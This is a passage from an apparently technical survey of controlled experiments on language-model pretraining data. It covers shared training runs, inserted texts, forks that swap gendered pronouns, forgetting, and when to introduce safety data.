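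Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, the outcome of an experiment that is in the run doesn't depend on which others are there too. This is the no-interference assumption again, with whole experiments as the units instead of documents.

Independence between experiments in this sense does not rule out interference within one. The ten experiments could be perfectly independent even if training on some arithmetic problems helps with all the other arithmetic problems.

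The definition also covers only runs that contain experiment i. Bordt and Pawelczyk use it to estimate each effect as the outcome with all n experiments minus Yᵢ(∅), which requires a model trained with none of them. Without such a model, an experimenter must also assume that the other experiments don't change experiment i's outcome when i is absent.

With ten experiments, checking the definition directly would take 1,023 training runs, one for every combination that contains at least one experiment.

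### Testing for interactions with short branches

Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore propose a cheaper check, continual pretraining dependence testing, which uses short forks from a saved checkpoint.

1. Start from the public model's checkpoint at step 100,000, including the optimizer's state.
2. Train for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by text from a single experiment.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract their values without any intervention.
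4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat for each of the other experiments.
5. Train one more branch with the text from all of them at once, which replaces about 10% of the data.

The results fill a table with one row for each branch and one column for each outcome. With two experiments it looks like this.

| Text added | Change in outcome 1 | Change in outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Y₁({1}) − Y₁(∅) | Y₂({1}) − Y₂(∅) |
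| Experiment 2 | Y₁({2}) − Y₁(∅) | Y₂({2}) − Y₂(∅) |
| Both | Y₁({1, 2}) − Y₁(∅) | Y₂({1, 2}) − Y₂(∅) |

If the experiments are independent and don't change each other's untreated outcomes, Y₂({1}) − Y₂(∅) and Y₁({2}) − Y₁(∅) should be close to zero. The bottom row should match each experiment's effect on its own outcome. With more than two experiments, the bottom row tests only the combination of all of them, so the check could miss interactions that cancel out.

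To test whether the method could detect an interaction, Bordt and Pawelczyk tried it on ten standard benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs affected each other, and training on all ten together raised scores by more, on average, than training on each one alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk conjecture that the benchmarks contain similar questions.

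Among the paper's own experiments, every effect of one experiment on another's outcome was small and statistically insignificant. The result was the same for a checkpoint at step 1,000,000, for models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and with 0.1% of the data replaced instead of 1%.

The public software that supports these experiments, *Pretrain Experiments*, lets a researcher insert chosen texts into the training data of an OLMo-2 or Olmo 3 checkpoint, continue training, and evaluate the result.

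### How small an interaction the short test can find

Benchmark scores fluctuate during training even when nobody intervenes. To measure this, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the model for 2,000 steps on unaltered data and tested it every 100 steps. They counted an effect as real only if it raised or lowered the score by more than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 scores.

This margin is wide, averaging about 3.7 standard deviations for 20 independent scores from a normal distribution. The test would miss an interaction of that size about half the time. If a score has a standard deviation of half a point, such an interaction is just under two points.

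Whether that matters depends on the size of the effect. In the short test, the arithmetic problems raised accuracy on the easiest questions by 45.4 points, so a two-point error would be unimportant. Four copies of a benchmark answer raised accuracy by only about one point in the full run, and a two-point interaction could obscure that gain. Comparing included questions with held-out ones gives some protection, because an interaction that shifts both groups equally cancels out, but an experiment that relies on the public model lacks this protection.

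Results from 100 steps may not hold for 100,000. The dose in the short test is a high share of the data, but one percent of 100 steps is only about 2 million tokens, whereas the full run contained 180 million tokens of arithmetic problems. The short test would not show interactions that build up slowly or arise only early in training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found some reassuring evidence when they spread the same benchmark answers over 50, 100 and 500 steps. The pattern was similar each time, with weaker effects in the longer branches. However, even the 500-step branch was only half a percent of the length of the full run.

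The short test could also exaggerate interactions, because it measures outcomes before the model has time to forget. Learning the answers to one benchmark helped with another in the short branches, but learning 17,000 answers in the full run didn't noticeably help with held-out questions. The two comparisons used different questions and doses, so this contrast is only suggestive.

The short test doesn't work for some experiments. The experiment on removed passages requires a model that has never trained on them, but the checkpoint has already done so many times, and leaving them out for another 100 steps makes no significant difference. Bordt and Pawelczyk had to omit this experiment from the short test, although it changed more tokens than any other with reported results. They add that other kinds of memorization may have the same problem, since which texts a model memorizes can depend on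 the rest of its data in complicated ways.

A direct check would compare the shared run with full runs that each contain one experiment. The Hubble project did this on a smaller scale.

### Hubble's random insertions

Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each of the four combinations, they trained a "perturbed" model with inserted texts and, as a control, a "standard" model without them. The inserted texts represent three kinds of risk. Passages from books and Wikipedia stand for copyrighted material, biographies and chats for private information, and benchmark questions for contaminated tests.

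Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies in the training data, though smaller collections used only some of these levels. For every text with 256 copies, about 28 had none and ten had one. To make sure that texts assigned zero copies did not appear in the training data, they removed 7,540 matching documents from the original data and dropped some short texts that already occurred in it. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and trimmed the sequence to its original length, so the perturbed model trained on nearly the same text in the same order as the standard one.

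The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The next table shows how well loss distinguished included texts from held-out ones after training on 500 billion tokens. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. MMLU is a benchmark of exam-style questions.

| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | MMLU, 1B model | MMLU, 8B model |
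|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Because the number of copies was random, differences between the rows reflect repetition and not the kind of text that people tend to repeat. As a check, the same calculation gave scores between 0.486 and 0.519 for the 8-billion-weight standard model, which had trained on none of the biographies.

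The number of copies doesn't fully describe the dose, however. A given number had a weaker effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, where the same copies make up five times as large a share. A dose-response curve from one run therefore applies to a training set of about that size. (Six further models, which received the texts during only part of the run, concern timing.)

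### Models trained on one kind of insertion

Wei and colleagues also trained three models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, each with insertions from only one domain (copyright, privacy or benchmarks). In the notation above, they compared Yᵢ({i}) with Yᵢ({1, 2, 3}) in full runs. On each domain, the model with all three kinds of insertions behaved like the model with only that domain's insertions.

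This is better evidence than the short branches provide, because the insertions and any interactions had all of training to take effect. It also took little compute at this scale, about 1,130 GPU-hours per model.

The comparison is not very sensitive, though. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 texts at each of the two lowest levels. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a difference of three or four points between two models could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error, but there is only one model for each domain, and measuring how much the models vary from run to run would require repeated runs with new seeds.

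Wei and colleagues limit their conclusion to whole domains and say that mapping all the interactions would be impractical. A single-domain model still contains every interaction within its domain. If one benchmark question changes the model's answer to another, it does so in both the benchmark-only model and the combined model, so comparing the two cannot detect this effect.

### Measuring spillover on texts with no copies

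The standard models can be used to measure spillover within a domain. In the earlier linear example, the spillover was the difference in held-out loss between the treated run and a control run. For Hubble, this means comparing the perturbed and standard models on the texts that were randomly assigned zero copies.

The spillover was different for each collection of texts, even in its direction.

| Texts with no copies | Perturbed model compared with standard model |
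|---|---|
| Synthetic biographies | Assigned them higher probability |
| PopQA, a set of factual questions | Slightly more accurate |
| HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings | Better in some settings and worse in others |
| WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references | Less accurate |
| ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words | Accuracy above 50% instead of near zero |

The biographies all follow one template, with nationalities, birthplaces and universities that go together plausibly. Training on some of them teaches the model the style and the associations, which makes the rest easier to predict. Comparing included and held-out biographies within the perturbed run would therefore understate how much the insertions improved the model's predictions.

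On WinoGrande, accuracy on the held-out questions fell, so a comparison within the run would overstate any gain on the included questions rather than understate it.

WinoGrande questions come in pairs with nearly the same wording and opposite answers. For instance, one sentence might say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and its twin that it is too small. "It" is the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second. Wei and colleagues inserted at most one question from each pair. The perturbed models did even worse on the twins of inserted questions than on other unseen questions, as one would expect if they had memorized the inserted answers and repeated them for the twins.

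The test format also mattered. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and others as sentences with the blank filled in. When they tested the multiple-choice questions as filled-in sentences, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. The same treatment can therefore appear to help or harm depending on how the experimenter measures the outcome.

The harm to unseen questions may depend on the format. In a separate evaluation with five solved examples before each question, the perturbed and standard 1-billion-weight models got the same WinoGrande scores, 0.59 after 100 billion tokens and 0.63 after 500 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small number of contaminated questions teaches a model those answers without making it better at the task.

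ELLie is the closest real counterpart to the invented country. Many of its items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Because the number of copies was drawn separately for each item, one item often got many copies while a close relative got none. The items were different enough to pass the check for duplicates, but the perturbed model still learned to answer the held-out ones. The held-out and included items shared a gain of more than 50 points, which the comparison within the run would miss.

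Wei and colleagues conclude that ELLie can't be used to study how the number of copies affects memorization. Drawing one copy count for each first sentence and applying it to all items that share that sentence would have prevented this particular leak.

### Larger treatments and similar experiments

Both studies used small treatments on purpose. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell substantially when repeated text made up more than 3% of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk say their approach works best when an outcome responds strongly to small changes in the data. They warn that changing a large fraction of the data for one experiment could alter the model's general behaviour and so affect the other experiments.

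Their short tests give a little evidence about treating larger shares of the data. When text from one experiment made up 5% of the data, the model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but the outcomes of the unrelated experiments stayed within their normal range. The branch that combined all the experiments changed about 10% of the data and also showed no interactions. Neither study tested shares this large in a full run, where a slight rise in loss could grow for much longer. A treatment that replaced a fifth of the training data would be well above what either study tested.

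Similarity between experiments may matter as much as size. The ten experiments mostly concerned unrelated things, such as arithmetic, trigger strings and random noise. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest that models can keep such experiments separate because pretraining already teaches many different tasks at once, and they advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. The interactions these studies found all involved related material, such as two sets of science questions or two items with the same first sentence. The null result for the ten experiments is therefore weak evidence that two experiments on how readily a model refuses requests could share a run, because that pair would be much more like the two sets of science questions than like arithmetic and random noise.

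Checking the data beforehand can prevent some interactions between experiments. In the experiment on removed passages, text from another experiment could have put a deleted passage back into the training data, so Bordt and Pawelczyk searched all the inserted text for the 1,000 passages. They hope that different groups will contribute experiments to one run, which would make such checks harder. In their own run, another research group designed the experiment with extra web text without knowing the details of the other experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not establish how many experiments a single run can hold.

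## Treating a late segment: the Pythia pronoun swap

Gender bias is a property of a whole model, so editing a random half of the documents can't show how much the training text contributes to it. Biderman and colleagues tested the text's contribution without a full control run. They went back to a late checkpoint of Pythia, changed the pronouns in the remaining data, and trained to the end again.

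Biderman and colleagues did this with four models trained on the deduplicated Pile, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Each fork started from the weights and optimizer state saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training (7% of the run, or about 10,000 of its 143,000 steps). The model then trained on the same data in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also ran a longer fork that began 63 billion tokens (21%) before the end.

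The edit changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones but not the reverse, so it was not a true swap. Biderman and colleagues write that they modified a majority of pronouns. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, states on the page for one of the altered models that it replaced all the masculine ones. Both can be true if most of the pronouns were originally masculine.

The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens and the run used 300 billion, so both altered stretches fall in a second pass through the data. The models had already trained on these documents once with the original pronouns. A model that had never trained on the masculine versions might have changed more.

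### Results on WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs

WinoBias is a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. Biderman and colleagues turned it into a multiple-choice test by putting the occupation where the pronoun would go and asking the model which pronoun could replace it. For example, in "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were", the model had to choose "him" or "her" for "the librarian". They counted the option with the higher probability as the model's answer. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it shows no bias.

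The score fell in every fork. The largest model changed direction during the altered stretch, from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring the opposite ones.

CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. This score also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias. It fluctuated a lot during training, and Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

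The Pythia paper suggests that larger models respond more to the pronoun swap because they can learn more complex relationships between words. But it uses similar reasoning to explain why larger models are less biased on WinoBias and more biased on CrowS-Pairs. Because this explanation can fit opposite trends, it needs a separate test.

The researchers checked for damage to general language ability with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts a word from the broader context of a passage. The altered models showed no major drop in accuracy.

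### A fork that uses the finished run as its control

Biderman and colleagues altered the whole of the last segment, so it had no untreated documents to compare with treated ones. They instead compared each altered model with the finished original. Because the original run already existed, they had to train only the altered fork. The full-run compute figures below come from their paper, and the fork figures are 7% or 21% of them.

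| Model | Full run (GPU-hours) | 7% fork | 21% fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 36 | – |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 178 | – |
| 1.4 billion | 7,120 | 498 | 1,495 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 2,345 | – |

The five forks would have taken about 4,550 GPU-hours, compared with 43,670 for a full control run at each size.

In potential-outcomes terms, the unit is the last segment of one run, and the fork lets the experimenter observe it both with and without the treatment. The difference between the branches is the total effect of treating that segment, given what the model had learned before it. This effect includes any spillover between altered documents, because the original branch contains no altered documents.

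The result measures the effect of changing pronouns late in training, not throughout it. Multiplying it by 100/7 to estimate the total effect would assume that every segment matters equally, but the learning rate had fallen to about a ninth of its peak by the time the short forks began. The 21% fork differs from the 7% fork in timing as well as in the amount of altered text.

Apart from the swapped pronouns, both branches of a fork train on the same documents at the same steps, so other influences from the data largely cancel out. If Biderman and colleagues had instead compared models trained on two different text collections, the collections would also have differed in topic, style and quality. They cite earlier work suggesting that even the order of the data can affect a model's bias.

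### Why a before-and-after comparison is weaker

A cheaper-looking alternative is to measure the model's bias at the checkpoint, train on altered data, and measure it again. This mixes the effect of the treatment with whatever would have happened anyway:

after − before = (altered end − original end) + (original end − checkpoint).

The first bracket is what the fork measures, and the second is ordinary training progress.

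Pythia's published LAMBADA scores give a rough idea of how much a model's accuracy can change late in training without the pronoun swap. The next table shows the original models' accuracy at step 93,000 and at the end of training.

| Model | Step 93,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| 410 million | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| 6.9 billion | 67.0% | 68.9% |

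Someone who had altered the data at step 93,000 and only compared the models before and after might have concluded that the treatment harmed the smallest model and helped the two largest. These changes happened over the last 35% of training, and the change over the last 7% was probably smaller. But the size and direction of the change differ between models, so there is no standard correction to subtract.

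Difference-in-differences can't remove this trend, because a model's bias has no held-out counterpart within the run. The original branch has to supply the trend.

### What else changes with the pronouns

A fork shows that the edit caused the difference between the branches, apart from random variation, but not which aspect of the edit mattered. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how the frequency of gendered terms affects stereotypes about occupations, but replacing "he" with "she" everywhere also makes "she" much more common overall.

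A general preference for "her" can make the WinoBias score look better than it should. Let F be the share of questions about female-stereotyped occupations to which the model answers "her", and M the same share for male-stereotyped occupations. If the test contains equal numbers of both, then

score = ½F + ½(1 − M) = ½ + ½(F − M).

Suppose F is 70% and M is 30% before the edit, giving a score of 0.70. After the edit, the model answers "her" almost every time, so F is 98% and M is 90%. The score falls to 0.54, close to no bias, but the odds of "her" are still 5.4 times as high for the female-stereotyped occupations as for the male-stereotyped ones.

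This can't fully explain the result for the 6.9-billion-weight model. A score below 0.5 requires M to be larger than F, so the model must have chosen "her" more often for male-stereotyped occupations than for female-stereotyped ones. This may have happened because the edit changed more sentences about jobs that men usually hold. A score only slightly below 0.5 could also be due to chance.

Bayes' rule separates the stereotype from the overall frequency:

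log [P(she | job) / P(he | job)] = log [P(job | she) / P(job | he)] + log [P(she) / P(he)].

The edit raises the last term, which is the same for every job. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this term by supplying the pronoun and measuring the probability of the occupation. In one example, the model assigned "doctor" a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a". That makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "he", and the comparison doesn't depend on how common each pronoun is. A test like this on the altered Pythia models would show whether the edit weakened the stereotypes themselves.

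Grammar is a smaller problem. "His book" should become "her book", but "the book was his" should become "the book was hers", so the software has to identify the role of each "his". The reverse edit is similarly difficult, because "her" can become either "him" or "his".

Names are harder to deal with, because if only the pronouns change, a story about Tom will call him "she", and a king will raise "her" sword. The model may then learn that pronouns are a poor guide to gender. That could move its WinoBias score towards 0.5 even if it still associated each occupation with the same gender. LAMBADA would not necessarily reveal this, but checking whether the model still continues "Tom said that" with "he" might.

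Lu and colleagues avoid such mismatches by leaving a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object that this leaves many stereotypes in place, such as Tom the powerful executive, so they swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender in US Social Security records and paired male and female names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. They matched on frequency because pairing James with a rare name like Sybil would make Sybil a new marker of masculine contexts.

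Their results suggest that much of the bias comes from names. They measured how strongly word vectors, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers, associated art with women and mathematics with men. Training on newspaper text gave an association of 1.32 on a standard scale. Adding a copy of the text with gendered words swapped reduced it to 0.67, and swapping names as well took it to −0.49. On Wikipedia the figures were 1.64, 1.58 and 1.06. An experiment that edits only pronouns may therefore understate how much of a model's bias comes from its training text.

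Hall Maudslay and colleagues also propose swapping gendered words in both directions, in each document with a probability of one half. Masculine and feminine words then become equally common on average, so the edit doesn't favour either gender. Both terms on the right of the equation above would be close to zero in the edited text. The unedited half still can't serve as a control group for the model's overall bias. (Randomizing by profession might provide one.)

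### Editing only the relevant documents

Nadkarni and colleagues ran a narrower version of the experiment on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They selected WinoBias sentence pairs that showed a bias, found the training documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences, and changed the pronouns only in those documents. They made the pronouns feminine for male-stereotyped professions and, in a separate experiment, masculine for female-stereotyped ones. A grammar parser resolved the ambiguous possessives.

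They made these edits early in training, at steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the smaller model and 2,000 to 2,150 for the larger one. The edits affected a fair number of documents but few tokens.

| Stereotype | Model | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1B | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Male | 7B | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Female | 1B | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Female | 7B | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

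Doses of this size are reasonable for a fork. In their short branches, Bordt and Pawelczyk generally found no measurable effect from changing 0.001% of the tokens, but clear effects at 0.1%. They avoided very large changes because a model that resumes training with its saved optimizer state has no warm-up period and responds poorly to a sudden shift in its data.

Nadkarni and colleagues gave the model a sentence and asked which profession the pronoun referred to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and otherwise identical sentences that went against it. Because the sentence supplies the pronoun, a general preference for "she" is much less likely to affect the result than in Pythia's version of the test.

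The difference in accuracy shrank in all four experiments. This is good support for the basic finding, because it holds in a different model family, at a different stage of training, for edits in both directions, and with a better measure of bias. But with only 18 sentence pairs, a single changed answer moves the accuracy on one version of the sentences by 5.6 percentage points.

The smaller OLMo model was more biased and improved more, whereas in Pythia the larger models responded more strongly. The OLMo experiments don't establish how model size affects the response, because the smaller model trained on edited data for 500 steps and the larger one for only 150.

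The narrower edit still has some of the broader one's side effects. Nadkarni and colleagues required only that a profession and a pronoun appear in the same document, so many of the changed pronouns probably referred to someone other than the person in that profession. The edit also left names and other gendered words unchanged.

### Mixed results on factual knowledge

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same method to study where models learn facts. They picked facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France. In the preceding stretch of training, they replaced documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case France and Paris. They replaced 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

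Replacing every document that mentioned either term prevented the learning completely. But this replaced between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, so the result is weak evidence about which ones the model needed. Moving documents with both terms to an earlier stretch of training helped the model learn some facts sooner, but not all.

Targeting documents with both terms barely changed accuracy on all the other facts, which is evidence that the treatment did not simply make the model worse at everything. The only equivalent comparison in the Pythia experiment is LAMBADA.

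Exam questions often can't be reduced to two terms, so they used search methods to find relevant documents. They replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question and retrained. The table shows accuracy on questions the model had just learned to answer, averaged over three runs. Always giving the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

| Test | Model | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Matches by meaning replaced |
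|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Every replacement reduced accuracy, but none brought it down to the baseline, possibly because the searches found the wrong documents. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the matches, it found that only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. The models may also have learned part of the answer from earlier data, or pieced it together from several documents. A weak result from a targeted edit can therefore mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the edit missed the relevant text.

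### Repeating the original branch

The "original data" column also shows a weakness of using the finished run as the control. Nadkarni and colleagues chose these questions because the model had answered all of them correctly at that point in training. When they repeated the stretch from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, the model answered only 78.0% to 89.8% correctly. They attribute the variation to distributing the computation across many GPUs.

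For the 7-billion-weight model on OpenBookQA, replacing the keyword matches reduced accuracy to 65.3%, a loss of 12.7 points compared with the repeated runs. The loss would look like 34.7 points if measured against the original checkpoint's 100%, but most of that would come from the choice of questions, some of which the model had answered correctly by luck.

Biderman and colleagues used standard benchmarks and didn't select questions this way, so their comparison doesn't have this built-in exaggeration. But each of their forks compares one altered branch with one original, so the amount of random variation is unknown. Repeating the unaltered segment would have helped to measure it and raised the compute from 7% of a run to 14%.

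The test itself adds uncertainty. Nadkarni and colleagues started from 783 sentence pairs, and with that many questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. It is more reassuring that the WinoBias score fell at all four model sizes. If the new pronouns had no effect and the variation at each size was independent, that would happen only one time in 16.

Repeating a fork from one checkpoint can't show whether the effect would be the same in a model with a different seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) recommend pairing a treated and an untreated model from the same checkpoint, then repeating the comparison across seeds. They released 25 separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model, to make this possible. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training Pythia with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and trained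 one copy of each model instead.

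## Why the timing of a treatment changes its effect

The pronoun swap experiment measured the effect of altering text in the last 7% or 21% of a run. The same edit could have a different effect over a whole run for three reasons. The model has had little time to forget late data, which makes a late treatment look stronger. The learning rate is usually low by then, so each document changes the weights less, which makes the treatment look weaker. The model has also already learned patterns that early data would have helped to form, which could make the effect look stronger or weaker.

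### Forgetting and the learning rate

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the first two influences. They repeated the midtraining stage of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, during which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 steps. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The control was the Allen Institute's original run, which used the same seed and, apart from the inserted documents, the same data.

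The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training on a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token by the end of the stage. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The document's position in the stage seemed to matter little. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rose by about 0.008 nats from the earliest positions to the latest. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it forgets almost nothing.

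Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps lead to a different conclusion. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

| Position of the document | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

Documents seen early in training had a much larger effect than those seen late, but the effect also had more time to fade, and most of it did. Across all positions, 68% of the effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true shares are probably lower, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 steps after the document, when the effect had already passed its peak.

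The separation isn't perfect, because a low learning rate may also slow forgetting, as Lesci and colleagues suggested for Pythia. If it does, the 82% reflects more than the short time left. Later training also matters. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect survived.

In this stage, scaling up the result of a late fork would therefore have given a roughly correct estimate of a document's effect on its own loss, but only because the two influences happened to cancel under this learning-rate schedule.

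### Hubble's timing models

The effects of timing did not cancel out in the Hubble project. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one part of each run. One model received them in the first half, another in the second half, and each of the other four in a single quarter. Each text had as many copies as in the main model, but the copies were closer together. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps in a quarter model, compared with every 188 steps in the main model.

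The model that received the texts in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more and yielded more extractable text than the main model, whose insertions were spread evenly. Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps, using Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies each. Memorization rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked once it had trained on all of them, and then declined.

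Hubble's learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004. It was down to about 0.0001 by the start of the last quarter of training, yet the latest texts left the strongest traces. One possible reason this result differs from the OLMo 2 experiment's is that Hubble's rate never reached zero. Hubble also used many more copies of each text and trained its models from scratch, whereas OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

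Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive text early in training. Their result also means that an experimenter who inserts texts only in the last quarter would overestimate how much the model memorizes when the same copies are spread over the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar pattern in their shared run, where later watermarks were easier to detect. The probability the model assigned to a batch also jumped right after the model trained on it, but much of that gain then disappeared.

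### One row at step 200

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured forgetting with full control runs, which was feasible because their models had only 124 million weights. They trained 32 models, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch at step 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate peaked. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row. All four runs with a given seed had identical weights up to that step.

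The rest of the new row was the same in every treated condition, so Speck and Shepard isolated the passage's effect by comparing runs trained on it with runs trained on a different passage in the same place. The table shows how much lower the loss on the passage was in the runs trained on it, in nats per token.

| Passage | 50 steps later | End of training | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
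|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 0.0389 | 0.0095 (p = 0.25) | 0.0249 |
| Real person | 0.0437 | −0.0093 (p = 0.71) | 0.0792 |

The early gain appeared with all eight seeds, but at the end the difference was not statistically significant for either the invented person or the real one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that would be statistically significant 80% of the time. For the invented person, the experiment would probably have detected the original gain if all of it had lasted, but could easily have missed a gain half that size. For the real person, even the full original gain was too small to detect reliably, so the lack of a significant difference at the end is weak evidence of forgetting.

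The null result doesn't contradict the results from OLMo 2 either. For the earliest documents in OLMo 2, 21% of the gain remained. If the same share had remained here, the effect for the invented person would have been 0.008 nats, about a third of the minimum detectable effect. The experiment also tested only one row, shown once, at one early step in a very small model, so it doesn't show that repeated or later text fades in the same way.

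Replacing the row changed the weights permanently. By the end of training, the distance between a treated model and its untreated counterpart was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. That distance was about the same whatever the row contained. Loss on other held-out text did not detectably differ between the two prose conditions. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how much of a treatment's effect remains.

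### When to introduce safety data

The influence of a model's existing behavior is harder to isolate. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text judged safe. They introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. This data included refusals and harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger. One version also put a special marker in harmful passages.

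Each treated model trained on the safety data from the point it was introduced until the end of the run, so all of them had seen it recently and at the same late learning rates. The differences between them must come from earlier in the run.

Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce safety data depended on how they generated text from the model. With ordinary generation, the models that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training produced the fewest harmful completions, and the model that never received it produced the most. After further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety behaviour, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning was best when they used a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-text marker.

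Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may absorb safety data more deeply once it has a general grasp of language. As they acknowledge, their design varies the amount of safety data along with its timing. The three treated models trained on the new mixture for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. The researchers reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This means more is not always better, but a moderate amount might work best whenever it is introduced. Putting the same amount into different parts of the run, as Hubble did, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

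Late data can change behaviour a lot, but later training can undo the change. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), midtraining a 12-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens raised the rate at which it followed a written charter from 22% to 65% in test cases where the charter conflicted with another motive. In a separate experiment with a different model, most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared when the fine-tuning data included examples both for and against the charter.

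### Testing data in a short final phase

Developers often use a short final phase of training to judge whether a new data source is worth including. They add the source to a partly trained model's data and gradually lower the learning rate to zero. For Llama 3, Meta did this with a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new source, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

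The Allen Institute used shorter tests for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes 19 tests of mathematics data, each mixing the source being tested with a similar amount of general text. Together, the tests used 130 billion tokens, fewer than three full final phases of 50 billion tokens each would use.

Short tests can rank data sources in the wrong order. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for final phases of 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. A tenth of the data came from the source being tested, and the control was an equally long phase without that source. On medical questions, web text rephrased by another model helped more than carefully filtered web text in short phases but less in longer ones. Two sources of mathematics data showed a weaker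 reversal.

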